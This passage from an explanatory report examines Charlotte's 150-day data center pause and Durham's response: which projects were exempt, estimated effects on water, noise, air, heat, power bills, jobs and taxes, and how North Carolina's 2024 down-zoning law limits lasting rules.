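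| Digital Moore's Chapel | 2,340,000, plus 224,000 of offices | 400 MW | Hyperscale | Exempt | First building under construction |
| Digital Uptown | 165,000 | 12 MW | Colocation | Exempt | Demolition of the old building began by August 31 |
| American Tower | Up to 40,000 | 3 MW | Edge | Paused | Rezoning on hold |

American Tower accounts for 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the power on the list and about 1 percent of the floor area.

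The council could also have stopped this project without a moratorium by voting against the rezoning. State law does not count rezonings as development approvals, so American Tower might argue that a moratorium cannot delay its petition, but winning that argument would not help it much.

### AREP Powerhouse

The council voted 7–2 in September 2023 to rezone this University City site, according to WRAL TechWire's *Charlotte City Council OKs development of big data center* (2023). The owner's vested right comes from that conditional zoning.

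The approved plan, Rhyne Land Holdings' *Rezoning Site Plan* (2023), allows up to 2.5 million square feet of data center space, twice the amount on the city's June list. A year after the vote, the investment firm Town Lane and the developer PowerHouse Data Centers (2024) announced that they had bought the land and would build the full 2.5 million square feet in five buildings. The city's smaller number may cover only the first buildings. If so, the companies can probably build the rest during the pause too.

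The two partners announced 300 MW for all five buildings, with the potential for more. If the city's range of 300 to 500 MW also covers the full campus, the project would use about half the power per square foot that the June list suggests. At that density, a 100,000-square-foot building, the largest that Durham County exempts, would draw 12 to 20 MW instead of 24 to 40.

The 2023 plan has some conditions that American Tower's lacks. The owner must take steps to reduce noise, such as facing equipment yards inward or installing acoustic panels, but the plan sets no decibel limit of its own. The owner must also leave a 50-foot buffer beside some nearby homes, although city rules may allow a narrower one. The county must receive at least five acres for a greenway and public access.

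The plan does not limit power, so PowerHouse could go from 300 to 500 MW without asking the council if Duke Energy could supply the electricity. To build more than 2.5 million square feet, it would need the council to amend the plan, and the pause would probably delay that request.

The city, which decides what the pause covers, lists PowerHouse's project as exempt. The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026) reported that the pause would apply to the first phase of the PowerHouse campus, but it gave no reason.

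The state of construction is less clear. In January 2025, the developer said in PowerHouse Data Centers' *PowerHouse Charlotte Project Team Currently Developing Huge Site for Upcoming Powered Shell* (2025) that the campus was in the permitting phase. In May 2026, city staff briefed the council on the water use of a data center near University Place, probably this one, and described it as under construction. Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, lists the campus as planned and expects it to open in 2027.

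PowerHouse expected an early supply of 15 MW in the last quarter of 2026 from an existing substation next door, according to Data Center Dynamics' *PowerHouse acquires 120 acres in Charlotte, North Carolina, for 300MW campus*. That is 5 percent of the 300 MW it announced. It planned to get more from a new substation it would build on the site with Duke Energy.

### Digital Moore's Chapel

Digital Realty, a large data center company based in Dallas, is behind both projects on the list with "Digital" in their names. It bought 156 acres in west Charlotte for $160 million in November 2024, then applied to build more than 3 million square feet of data center space there, according to Bisnow's *Digital Realty Plans Major Data Center Expansion Across Southeast*. The plan is listed at 2.34 million square feet on the city's June list, so it seems to have shrunk by more than a fifth.

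On May 19, 2025, the council unanimously decided not to send the rezoning back to the Zoning Committee, according to tldrgov. City staff say the rezoning was approved that year and treat the project as vested for the same reason as AREP Powerhouse.

Digital Realty found a customer for half the campus before Charlotte adopted its pause. In early 2026, it signed its largest lease ever, for 200 MW in Charlotte, with a hyperscale cloud company that it did not name, according to MarketBeat. The lease covers almost 67 times as much power as the project that the pause stopped. The customer plans to use the space mainly for AI inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests.

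A directory entry in Baxtel's *PowerHouse* lists the lease in the first of the campus's two buildings and reports that construction began in 2026. There is no sign yet of work on the second building, but the vested right should let Digital Realty start that work during the pause.

### Digital Uptown and the rule on complete applications

Digital Realty's smaller project needed no rezoning because the site's zoning allows a data center by right. The company bought the Court Arcade, a 1920s office building on East Trade Street beside its existing data center, and planned a four-story, 12 MW building in its place, according to Data Center Map's *725 East Trade Street*. WSOC-TV's *Charlotte data center project moves forward without public input, raising questions* reported that council member LaWana Mayfield objected to the public having no say in the process.

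Digital Uptown has no conditional zoning, so it lacks the kind of vested right that the two hyperscale campuses have. In June, the city listed it only as a "by-right project in permitting," which does not show whether it had a building permit yet. Its exemption may therefore depend on how city staff read the law.

State law's exemption for complete applications covers special use permits, not ordinary by-right projects. Staff described it more broadly, telling a council committee that it covers any project with a complete application for a development approval. City Attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite gave the council much the same summary, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Approves 150-Day Pause On New Data Center Projects*.

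If Digital Realty had filed a complete application but had no building permit on June 8, the city could probably have delayed the project until the pause ended, unless the company had already spent heavily in reliance on an earlier approval.

A city can exempt more projects than state law requires. But staff presented this exemption as a legal requirement, so council members may not have known they had a choice. If Digital Uptown depended on the exemption, the choice affected a project that needs four times as much power as American Tower's.

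A stricter pause that stopped the city from reviewing plans for the new building might not have saved the Court Arcade, though, because demolishing an office building is separate from applying to build a data center. Mecklenburg County had approved a demolition permit by mid-August, according to WSOC-TV's *Historic Uptown building facade could be torn down for data center* (2026). The developer had originally planned to keep the 100-year-old facade, but the permit cited feasibility problems. Crews tore the facade down on August 31, twelve weeks into the pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Historic Uptown facade demolished for data center* (2026).

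### Could the city have stopped the approved projects?

Some residents and council members wanted to stop projects the city had already approved. Council member Victoria Watlington, who supported the pause, opposed this because of the legal cost to taxpayers, WSOC-TV reported. JD Mazuera Arias had argued in May that legal risk should not come before human risk.

The city faced substantial legal risk because Digital Realty had paid $160 million for its land and signed a record lease. If the city unlawfully blocked the campus and the company lost that customer, the company could seek damages far larger than the legal fees in an ordinary zoning case. How much a court would award is uncertain, partly because the company would still own the land and could use or sell it.

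State law makes an exception for imminent threats to public health or safety. Watlington wanted to use the 150 days to find out whether hyperscale data centers posed such a threat. This was more practical than stopping the projects in June, before the city had evidence it could defend in court.

Proving an imminent threat would still be difficult. The hyperscale campuses were not yet running, and a court might not consider harm imminent if it would start a year or more later. The research report the city commissioned describes some environmental effects specific to Charlotte. But after extending the pause in October, the city said approved projects could continue, and it does not appear to have declared an imminent threat since.

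### Projects that were not on the list

Comparing 3 MW with 712 to 912 MW understates the effect of the pause because it counts only projects the city had listed by June 1. The pause also blocks by-right projects that developers had not yet filed, which the council could not otherwise have refused. These could have been similar to Digital Uptown or much larger.

It is hard to know how many developers would have applied, because they have little reason to announce a by-right project before filing plans, and the city has no applications to count during the pause. Digital Realty's 200 MW lease shows that companies want to build in Charlotte. The city already has about 40 data centers, according to a count by the television station WCNC that Bisnow cited.

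The city's June 1 list is also weak evidence against a large backlog, because it included only one by-right project even though developers had a strong reason to file quickly. The council had debated a pause in public since April, and staff said on June 1 that anyone who filed a full set of construction plans before it began would be exempt. But a developer who started work on a large project in April might not have finished the plans by June, and others could have filed in the last week before the pause.

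One larger project may have been missing from the list. Hoodline's *Data Center Gold Rush Poised to Remake Charlotte's University City* (2026) reported in March that city records showed a pending petition to rezone 78.5 acres near Galloway Road, in the University City area. The petitioner, Tribute Companies, wanted permission for up to 1.3 million square feet of data centers or homes.

If the company used all of that space for data centers, they would draw about 95 MW at Digital Uptown's power density, or about 220 MW at that of Digital Moore's Chapel. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times American Tower's 3 MW.

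The city may have left the petition off its list because the company had withdrawn it, dropped the data center option or not yet decided what to build. Hoodline's account may also be unreliable, since it made an error about Durham County's vote. If the petition was still active in June and included data centers, the pause would have blocked that part of it, but Tribute could perhaps still have asked the council to approve the homes.

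## What is known about the effects on water, noise, power bills and taxes?

Neither of Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses is known to have opened, so every local figure for their effects on the city's water, air or power supply is a forecast. Some widely repeated forecasts are doubtful.

Charlotte's main outside research is a report by the World Resources Institute. According to the city, the report outlines the known effects of data centers and how other local governments have responded, and assesses some environmental effects specific to Charlotte. Staff also gave a council committee a summary of environmental effects on August 3. The city's slides explain how cooling, generators and waste heat can cause problems, but don't quantify them.

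Much of the detailed research comes from places with far more data centers. The World Resources Institute counted just over 3,900 data centers in the United States in late January. About 60 percent were in ten states, and Virginia had the most.

### Two ways to cool a data center

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat by evaporating water. This takes relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water. About 80 percent of the water evaporates, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2025), which took the figure from a Google environmental report.

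A closed-loop system often holds a mixture of water and glycol, a type of antifreeze. The operator needs new water only to fill the loop and occasionally to flush it. The Georgia district recommends closed loops over evaporative cooling, but warns that they cost more to build, take up more space and use more electricity.

Water use can vary greatly with the type of cooling. Developers in the Atlanta area have requested as much as 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling, compared with a typical 5,000 to 50,000 for closed-loop systems, according to Georgia Water Planning, the state's water planning website. The site also reports that developers are shifting toward closed loops and that most proposals do not involve millions of gallons.

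Charlotte city staff say the building code prevents the city from requiring a particular cooling system, such as a closed loop. A developer can still offer a closed loop as a condition of a rezoning, as American Tower did.

### Does 1.2 million gallons a day equal 4,000 homes?

The staff estimate of up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer was for the data center near University Place. Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) identified that data center as AREP Powerhouse.

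Equating 1.2 million gallons a day with the use of 4,000 homes assumes 300 gallons per home, which is high for Charlotte. Charlotte Water's *At a Glance* (2025) bases the average customer's bill on 7 Ccf a month, or about 172 gallons a day (one Ccf is 748 gallons). At that rate, 1.2 million gallons would supply nearly 7,000 homes. Staff may have been thinking of summer use, when people water their lawns, but if they meant an average home, their comparison understated the site's demand.

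At its summer peak, the site would use about 1 percent of the roughly 125 million gallons of drinking water that Charlotte Water pumps on an average day. Axios reported that all of the utility's customers use only 11 million gallons a day, which would raise the site's share to 11 percent. The 11 million figure must be wrong, because Charlotte Water serves more than a million people and they would have only about 11 gallons each per day. Axios also wrote that the data center already uses the water, but the developer does not expect to finish the first building until spring 2027.

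It is less clear how much of the campus the staff figure of 1.2 million gallons a day covers. In May, builders were working on the first of five data centers there, Axios reported. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 1.2 million gallons a day could cool roughly 130 MW of computing, but the developer plans at least 300 MW. Either the figure covers only part of the campus, or the cooling system would remove much of the heat without evaporating water. If the whole campus relied on evaporation at full load, it could need 2.8 to 4.6 million gallons on a hot day.

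Water use differs widely between two other North Carolina sites. WFAE reported the figures for both, and the last column divides daily water use by power.

| Site | Power | Water use | Gallons a day per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Forest City | 30 MW | 4.2 million gallons in all of 2024 | About 380 |
| Apex proposal, withdrawn | 300 MW | Up to 1 million gallons a day | Up to 3,300 |
| AREP Powerhouse | 300–500 MW | Up to 1.2 million gallons a day in summer | 2,400–4,000 |

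The Meta figure is a yearly average, while the other two are maximums, so comparing them overstates the gap. Meta's Forest City site also opened in 2012, and Rob Cox, an energy expert at UNC Charlotte, told WFAE that until recently most data centers were built "for storing grandma's pictures at some level" and that the shift to AI was just beginning. Denser AI computing produces more heat in the same space. Although Forest City is good evidence that a data center can use little water, it is therefore weak evidence that Charlotte's new campuses will do so.

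### Why the hottest days matter

A utility has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Data centers with evaporative cooling use the most water in hot weather, when residents also use more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, finds that a large data center's peak summer demand often exceeds 1 million gallons a day and could reach 8 million at some planned sites. Many American water systems lack the spare capacity for that, even where a region has enough water over the year.

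Charlotte already requires a water impact study from every large user and charges developers for upgrades to the system. Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026), a summary of an August task force meeting, also describes a Charlotte Water program to make sure the system has enough capacity. Some data centers reduce the demand for drinking water by cooling their equipment with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. But according to the same summary, the local government cannot legally restrict how much water data centers use.

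Drought is a separate problem, because a utility with large enough pipes can still run short of river water. In 2026 Charlotte imposed its first mandatory water restrictions since the drought of 2007–2009, council member Dimple Ajmera wrote in *Mandatory Water Restrictions Are Here*. She objected to letting companies build data centers by right while the city asked residents to conserve water.

The Catawba-Wateree Water Management Group left future demand from large data centers out of its 2026 long-range water plan because it had too little reliable information, according to *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026). The plan therefore doesn't show whether the river can support more of them. The comments come from the Catawba Riverkeeper Foundation, which supported the pause and wants developers to disclose planned water and power use, then report actual use once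 a site opens. The foundation also wants large data centers to follow the basin's drought protocol, which reduces withdrawals in stages as supplies fall.

### The water used to make electricity

Most power plants also use water for cooling, and generating a data center's electricity can take more water than the data center uses on site. The Riverkeeper group calculated that supplying the 400 MW Digital Moore's Chapel campus would take about 5.2 million gallons a day from Lake Wylie, based on Catawba Nuclear Station's use of about 30 million gallons a day to produce 2,300 MW.

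The arithmetic is right, but it is based on a nuclear plant supplying all of the campus's power. In 2023, nuclear plants produced half of Duke Energy's electricity in the area, natural gas 35 percent, coal 9 percent, and solar and hydropower 6 percent (Boraks, 2023, *Charlotte's lower-carbon energy mix attracts development*). Modern gas plants generally use less water per unit of electricity than nuclear plants, and solar panels use almost none, so 5.2 million gallons is probably too high for the real mix. The campus would also have to run at full load all day to reach that figure.

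National estimates also attribute most of data centers' water use to the power plants that supply them. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct use by American data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. It cites an analysis that found that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023, more than eleven times as much. Hager (2026) reached the same conclusion about Arizona in *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them*.

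The gap depends heavily on what researchers count. Notes from the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network (NCEJN, 2026) cite a United Nations University estimate that data centers worldwide used 448 billion kilowatt-hours last year, and that generating that power consumed 1.2 trillion gallons of water. That is about 2.7 gallons per kilowatt-hour, five times the rate at Catawba Nuclear Station. Some estimates include water that evaporates from hydropower reservoirs, which can greatly raise the total.

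A closed loop saves water on site but needs more electricity, and generating that electricity also uses water. At the nuclear station's rate of water use, generating about 92 MW for a day takes 1.2 million gallons. If a closed loop let AREP Powerhouse avoid using 1.2 million gallons on a summer day but drew an extra 30 MW, it would still save about 800,000 gallons overall. It would save water as long as it drew less than about 92 MW extra. On cooler days there would be less water to save, so the break-even point would be lower.

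Evaporative cooling at the campus would usually use treated drinking water, while a power plant takes raw water from a lake. Closed-loop cooling therefore reduces demand on Charlotte Water, even if it saves less water in the river basin than it first appears to.

### Noise

An August flyer from NCEJN (2026) puts the noise from cooling systems at 85 to 95 decibels, roughly as loud as a gas lawn mower sounds to the person pushing it. That range is useful only with a distance from the source, because sound fades as it spreads.

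In open air, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cooling unit that measures 90 decibels at 10 feet would measure about 60 at 320 feet. Ten identical units together would measure about 70 at that distance, and a wall or building in between would lower the level. So two data centers with the same equipment can expose their neighbors to very different amounts of noise.

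The usual decibel scale also gives little weight to low-frequency sound, such as the hum residents often complain about. Charlotte's staff are studying whether to address low-frequency noise in the city's noise ordinance, which already limits sound levels and adds restrictions near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities. The city has more power to control noise than any of the other main harms in dispute.

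Neither Charlotte nor Durham appears to have published noise measurements from a local data center. *What happens when a data center moves into your backyard?* (Montes Lara, 2026) reports that residents in Conover, northwest of Charlotte, complained about dust and noise from a data center project behind their homes. Dust is mostly a problem during construction, so their complaints may reflect the construction period more than life beside a finished site.

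### Backup generators and air pollution

Exhaust from diesel backup generators contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can harm the lungs and heart. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centers, researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University found that emissions from the generators in some cases exceeded those of nearby power plants.

*Backup Generators for Data Centers Threaten Community Health*, from the conservation group NCLCV, cites an analysis for The Washington Post that found that running Virginia's 10,500 data center generators for less than an hour a week, on average, would have the same effect on public health as five power plants. The analysis used emissions permits, which set limits on what operators can release, so actual emissions may be lower.

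Large generators often supply 2 to 3 MW each, so Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses might need about 230 to 450, or 2 to 4 percent of Virginia's total. If the health effects scaled in proportion, running them as often as Virginia's would do about a tenth to a fifth as much harm as one of those power plants. This estimate is rough, because the harm also depends on the generators' age, the wind and how many people live nearby. But it suggests that the risk is mainly local, and that a long outage on a day with poor air quality would be worse than routine testing.

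Mecklenburg County issues the air permits, and the state and federal governments set the standards. Charlotte cannot tighten those standards on its own, though its staff are considering whether to limit the use of fossil-fuel systems to emergencies and testing.

### Heat

Servers turn electricity into heat, so a site's heat output can be estimated from its electricity use. At full load, Digital Moore's Chapel would give off about 400 MW of heat on its 156 acres, or more than 600 watts per square meter. That is about three times the sunlight the land receives, averaged over day and night.

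Estimating how warm the neighborhood would get is much harder, because hot air rises, wind spreads it, and an evaporative system carries much of the heat away in water vapor. City staff told the committee that data centers can measurably warm the area around them through waste heat and through roofs and pavement that absorb sunlight, but they gave no temperature for Charlotte. UNC Charlotte's *Jacob (Jack) Scheff joins Queen City News to discuss the environmental impact* lists localized heating among the unresolved questions, partly because many of the largest sites approved in the Carolinas are still under construction.

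American Tower's building would release less than 1 percent as much heat as Digital Moore's Chapel. Any effect from it would probably be hard to detect beyond the site.

### How many homes could 300 MW supply?

Campaigners and officials often express a data center's power demand as the number of homes that would use the same amount, but they assume very different amounts of power per home. Slides by NCEJN (2026) compare a 900 MW project to 600,000 North Carolina homes, or 200,000 homes for every 300 MW. The table shows the power per home implied by this and three other comparisons, in kilowatts (kW), or thousands of watts.

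| Source | Comparison | Power per home | Electricity per home per year | Homes equal to 3 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Pines Regional Council | 300 MW for 250,000 American homes | 1.2 kW | 10,500 kWh | 2,500 |
| NCEJN | 900 MW for 600,000 North Carolina homes | 1.5 kW | 13,100 kWh | 2,000 |
| University of Kansas | 1 MW for 650 homes | 1.5 kW | 13,500 kWh | 1,950 |
| Developers in Matthews | 600 MW for 180,000 homes | 3.3 kW | 29,200 kWh | 900 |

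NCEJN's rate is reasonable for North Carolina, where many homes use electricity for both air conditioning and heating. It nearly matches the rate in slides from the University of Kansas. The Central Pines Regional Council based its comparison on American homes in general, which use somewhat less electricity. By these measures, American Tower's 3 MW project would use as much electricity as 2,000 to 2,500 homes.

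The Matthews figure comes from the town's mayor, John Higdon, who told WSOC-TV what the developers had said about their project. A typical home doesn't average 3.3 kW over a year, but it could easily draw that much on a freezing morning with the heat on, so the developers may have compared their project with homes at peak demand. That comparison helps a utility plan enough power plants for the coldest morning, but it makes a data center's yearly consumption look much smaller.

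At NCEJN's rate, Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses would use as much power at full load as about 470,000 to 600,000 homes. Their actual use would probably be lower, because data centers don't always run at full capacity. For comparison, Charlotte Water has about 338,000 service connections, including businesses.

The previous zoning allowed 600 houses on the AREP Powerhouse site, Boraks reported in 2023. Together, those houses would have drawn about 0.9 MW on average and used roughly 100,000 gallons of water a day. The campus would draw more than 300 times as much power and could use about 12 times as much water on a summer day.

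### Can a data center raise other people's power bills?

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' power bills. A utility recovers the large fixed costs of its power plants and lines from all its customers. A data center helps pay those costs, but it can also force the utility to build more plants or lines.

If a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. A data center that draws about 114 MW nonstop would add 1 billion kilowatt-hours to annual sales.

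- If the existing plants have room, the fixed cost falls to about 9.1 cents for everyone.
- If the utility needs new plants and lines that cost $200 million a year, it rises to about 10.9 cents.
- If the data center closes while the utility is still paying for the new plants, the remaining customers have to cover 12 cents.

The effect on power bills depends on whether the utility has spare capacity and on how regulators divide the costs. Regulators can assign large users a higher share, or require them to sign long contracts with minimum payments so that other customers don't pay for abandoned projects. Senate Bill 730, which the state legislature was considering, would require some protections of this kind.

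The National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether data centers are the main cause of rising electricity rates. Utilities also have to replace old plants, repair storm damage and buy fuel, so a higher bill in a city with new data centers doesn't show what caused the increase.

Duke Energy's forecasts of demand from large customers, and its plans for meeting that demand, are crucial for Charlotte. The forecasts can be too high because a developer can request power for the same project in several places and build only one. Duke could run short of power if it waits too long to build, but building for every request could leave its customers paying for plants they don't need.

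The North Carolina Utilities Commission, a state agency, approves Duke's electricity rates and decides how to divide costs among homes, businesses and factories. A city pause cannot set those rates. Charlotte's customers also share a power system with many other communities, so a 300 MW project that moved from Charlotte to another county Duke serves could affect a Charlotte family's bill almost as much.

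The pause could affect power bills only by reducing total new demand on Duke's system, and the one project it is known to have stopped would add just 3 MW.

More demand for electricity can also increase pollution from power plants. Scheff warned that new electricity use will mean burning more fossil fuels, which could reverse decades of progress on carbon emissions. In 2023, AREP's Greg Rowles told Charlotte's council that half of Duke's power came from "various renewable sources." Boraks pointed out that most of that half was nuclear power. Even the corrected mix doesn't show which fuels Duke would use to supply a new campus. Existing nuclear plants already run most of the time, so gas plants could meet most of the extra demand until Duke builds something else.

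### Jobs

Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterward. City staff estimated that a site typically has 20 to 50 employees and pays technicians about $54,000 to $80,000 a year, Axios reported. Fifty technicians earning $80,000 each would make $4 million a year in total, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that a campus costs.

Forest City's experience supports the low estimate. WFAE reported that Meta's data center there "didn't offer a lot of jobs" after construction but brought few of the problems people associate with data centers. Town Manager Janet Mason called Meta an excellent neighbor and said its employees volunteered after Hurricane Helene.

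A large campus could employ more people, since five buildings may need more staff than one. Digital Moore's Chapel also has 224,000 square feet of planned offices. At 200 square feet per worker, they could hold about 1,100 people, but only if the owner builds them and finds tenants.

The unions that opposed Charlotte's extension were mainly concerned with construction work, where the case for data centers is strongest. A campus with several buildings can keep electricians busy for years as crews move from one building to the next. Operators also replace equipment regularly, which brings back some of that work. But construction jobs last only as long as companies keep building, so a city that relies on them needs a steady supply of new projects.

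Real estate groups count more jobs than those on site. In a paper published by the local Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition (REBIC, 2026), they point to security and landscaping contractors that have served one facility for 15 years. They also argue that hospitals, banks and universities in Charlotte depend on data centers, and give Atrium Health's virtual doctor program as an example.

It is fair to include the contractors. The wider argument is weaker because a hospital can use servers in another county or state for most purposes. Those jobs depend on a data center, but it only has to be nearby for services that need a very fast response. That benefit applies more to American Tower's small project than to a hyperscale campus whose customer serves users across the country.

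### Property taxes

Property tax is probably the largest direct benefit to local government. A data center's owner pays tax on the land, the building and the equipment inside, which can be worth more than the land and building. The data center adds few children to the schools and little traffic, so most of the money can pay for services elsewhere.

Tax revenue from a data center can change quickly because computers lose value much faster than buildings. Suppose a campus has $200 million in land and buildings and $800 million in equipment, and the combined city and county tax rate is 75 cents per $100 of value. The owner pays $7.5 million in the first year. If the equipment falls to a quarter of its original value before the owner replaces it, the yearly bill drops to $3 million. New servers would raise the bill again.

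A council should therefore ask for estimates that cover at least ten years and include assumptions about when the owner will replace the equipment. A first-year figure alone is likely to make the benefit look too large. FAS's *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, tracks the taxable value of data centers over time in six jurisdictions.

Taxes from a data center go to the whole city and county, but the harm falls more heavily on people who live nearby. In Conover, Catawba County leaders described the data center as a major investment, while its neighbors had dust and noise. People beside a site receive only a small part of the benefit unless the owner also agrees to reduce noise or pay for local improvements.

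### State tax breaks

North Carolina has tried to attract data centers by exempting some of their purchases from sales tax. Governor Josh Stein questioned these exemptions in April and in June asked legislators to end all of them for large data centers by 2032. The budget deal that legislators reached in July removed only the exemption for electricity and left at least two others, according to *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax breaks* (Skibell, 2026).

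The state Commerce Department estimated that ending the electricity exemption could save $20 million a year. That amount could grow quickly, since one additional 300 MW campus could raise it by about two-thirds. Running at full load, the campus would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost $184 million, and the state's 7 percent tax on electricity would bring in about $13 million.

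The remaining exemptions probably matter more to developers than the electricity exemption. Skibell reported that Stein's full proposal was meant to restore "millions if not billions of dollars" to the state budget. If the larger figure is roughly right, the electricity exemption was a small part of the total.

These tax breaks weaken the fiscal case for data centers more for the state than for a city. Charlotte can collect property tax on a data center even if the state gives up the sales tax on its servers. But Charlotte residents also pay state taxes, so a full account would subtract their share of the lost revenue. The city cannot change the exemptions.

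### Would a pause just move projects elsewhere?

Opponents of a pause argue that it sends jobs and tax revenue elsewhere. Amazon is building an AI campus with 22 buildings in Richmond County, east of Charlotte, which is good evidence that developers have alternatives. WSOC-TV reported that the project includes a new fire station for the city of Hamlet and a new substation. Rick Watkins, who chairs the county commission, called it "hope for the next generation."

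Rowles also told Charlotte's council in 2023 that power shortages in major data center markets had pushed customers to look at other areas. A long pause in Charlotte could likewise lead companies to take projects elsewhere.

But developers consider power, land and fast internet connections as well as local rules. Rowles named Charlotte's data service, internet connection points and energy supply as reasons to build there. A company that needs to be close to users in Charlotte may wait, while one that mainly needs cheap land and a large power supply may build elsewhere. As pauses spread, developers also have fewer places where they can be confident of quick approval.

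National figures don't show how often projects move elsewhere. The Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed projects, worth $41 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Some of those companies may have built the same capacity elsewhere, and some may have had other reasons to cancel.

The effect on Charlotte of losing a project depends on where the project goes. If it moves to a neighboring county, Charlotte loses the property tax but avoids the noise and the demand on its water system, and local electricians may still get the work. If it leaves the Carolinas, the electricians probably lose that work, but Duke Energy has less new demand to meet.

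## What lasting rules can the two cities write?

Charlotte and Durham can probably require noise studies, set noise limits and attach conditions to rezonings. They cannot safely ban data centers from land where zoning already allows them, because a 2024 state law requires written consent from every affected owner. The law is a bigger obstacle for Charlotte, whose code allows data centers by right in eight zoning districts. Durham's code had no category for them, and it is unclear whether that gives the city more freedom.

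### The down-zoning law

North Carolina has long barred people from asking a council to down-zone a neighbor's land, or reduce what can be built there, without the neighbor's consent. But the council could make the same change on its own initiative, and cities relied on that power to update their zoning.

Late in 2024, the legislature restricted local governments' power to down-zone land, in a section of a disaster recovery act (Session Law 2024-57, often called Senate Bill 382). Joyce, Lovelady and Morris (2026) explain in *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* that a local government now needs the written consent of every affected landowner before it can even initiate a down-zoning. The law applies retroactively, voiding any down-zoning that a council adopted without consent after June 14, 2024.

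A zoning change counts as down-zoning if it does any of these three things:

- It lowers the density of development below what the land's "previous usage" allowed.
- It leaves the land with fewer permitted uses than its previous usage allowed.
- It creates a nonconformity outside a residential district, which means that something already on the land, such as a building or a parking lot, no longer meets the rules.

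The consent requirement nearly gives each owner a veto. If a change would affect 2,000 lots and 1,999 owners sign, the law, read literally, still stops the council from adopting it. The council could leave out the last lot, but the owner who refuses may well be the one planning to build a data center.

Carolina Journal's *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning* defends the law. The case for it is strongest for an owner who paid a high price for ten acres because the zoning allowed a data center. Without the law, that owner can lose much of the money if the council changes the zoning a year later, and courts rarely order compensation unless the land loses nearly all its value. The argument is weaker for an owner who never planned a data center. Someone who bought an old warehouse site to store furniture also gets a protected right to build a 400 MW campus there.

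Carolina Journal concedes that the law is hard to work with, because cities cannot realistically get consent from everyone in a large area and even a careful code rewrite can accidentally create a nonconformity. It suggests that planners exempt any property where a new rule would create one, and that the legislature clarify terms such as "residential zoning district." The exemption would not help with a rule that reduces the allowed density or uses.

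The law had critics among Republicans, who controlled the legislature. Within five months, Republican state senators sponsored a bill that would restore most of the lost power, according to *Twilight Zone?* (2026) in the Wake Forest Law Review.

### Charlotte's eight districts and Durham's missing category

The eight districts where Charlotte allows data centers by right include land next to homes and the center of Uptown, Axios reported. Removing data centers from any of them would reduce the permitted uses of the land. *Twilight Zone?* uses the same example, explaining that where zoning allows data centers, a city cannot bar new ones and exempt existing ones unless all the affected owners agree in writing. In their August 3 slides, City of Charlotte planners also listed removing data centers from those districts among the things the city can't do.

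Durham has an argument that Charlotte lacks. The law protects uses "specified in a zoning ordinance or land development regulation," and Durham's code did not specify data centers. The city could argue that no owner had a right to build one, so a new data center category with strict limits would not take away any existing right.

The planning department's history weakens this argument. Developers had filed earlier data centers under categories such as light industrial, so an owner could answer that Durham has always allowed them under another name. In their slides for local officials, *New Limits on Down-Zoning in North Carolina*, Joyce and Lovelady (2025) warn that rules for new uses will probably count as down-zoning.

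The department's poor records might help the city. If staff approved a warehouse without knowing that it would hold servers, they never decided that the zoning allowed a data center. An approval that described the servers would be much better evidence for the owner.

### A 500-foot rule under each code

Suppose each city required 500 feet between a data center and the nearest home, the kind of rule Charlotte council member LaWana Mayfield asked about in October. On a square ten-acre industrial lot, 660 feet on each side, with houses just past one edge, the rule would leave a strip 160 feet deep, or about 2.4 acres. If there were houses along two opposite edges, there would be no room for a data center.

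In Charlotte, the owner could build a data center on most of her ten acres today. Losing three quarters of the site looks like a cut in density, and Joyce and Lovelady list larger setbacks for solar farms as a possible down-zoning. The city could reply that she can fit the same floor area on the remaining strip by building higher, though Joyce and Lovelady leave open whether extra height solves the problem. The reply fails if there are houses on both sides, because the rule would then remove a permitted use from her lot in practice.

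Existing data centers pose a separate problem, because one that stands 300 feet from a home would become nonconforming on the day the rule took effect. The city could avoid this by applying the rule only to new buildings, but it would then have two sets of rules. Joyce and Lovelady expect the law to push cities toward this approach. The landowner with the empty lot could still object about density and uses.

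In Durham, the outcome depends on whether the old code allowed data centers. If a court decides it never did, the 500-foot rule is part of a new permission, and the landowner gains the right to build on 2.4 acres. If the court decides that "light industrial" already included data centers, she is in the same position as in Charlotte.

| Unsettled question | Answer that helps the city | Answer that helps the owner |
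|---|---|---|
| What does "previous usage" mean? | How the owner actually used the land, so an empty lot may have little to lose | Whatever the zoning allowed |
| How should a court measure the density of a commercial site? | By floor area, which she can keep by building higher | By how much of the land she can build on |
| Is a use still "permitted" if it needs a special use permit? | Yes, so Charlotte could require one for every hyperscale data center | No, so the law protects by-right approval |
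| Did Durham's older categories include data centers? | No, so new rules add a use | Yes, so new rules restrict one |

Kasey Moraveck has proposed requiring a special use permit for each hyperscale data center. Charlotte might be able to do this, but an owner whose zoning already allows a data center by right would have a strong incentive to sue.

The state's appeals courts do not appear to have settled any of these questions, though Eco TIP West raised the law in its case against Chatham County. In September, the UNC School of Government's *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* (2026), a workshop for local officials, still listed the effect of the down-zoning limits among the questions to explore.

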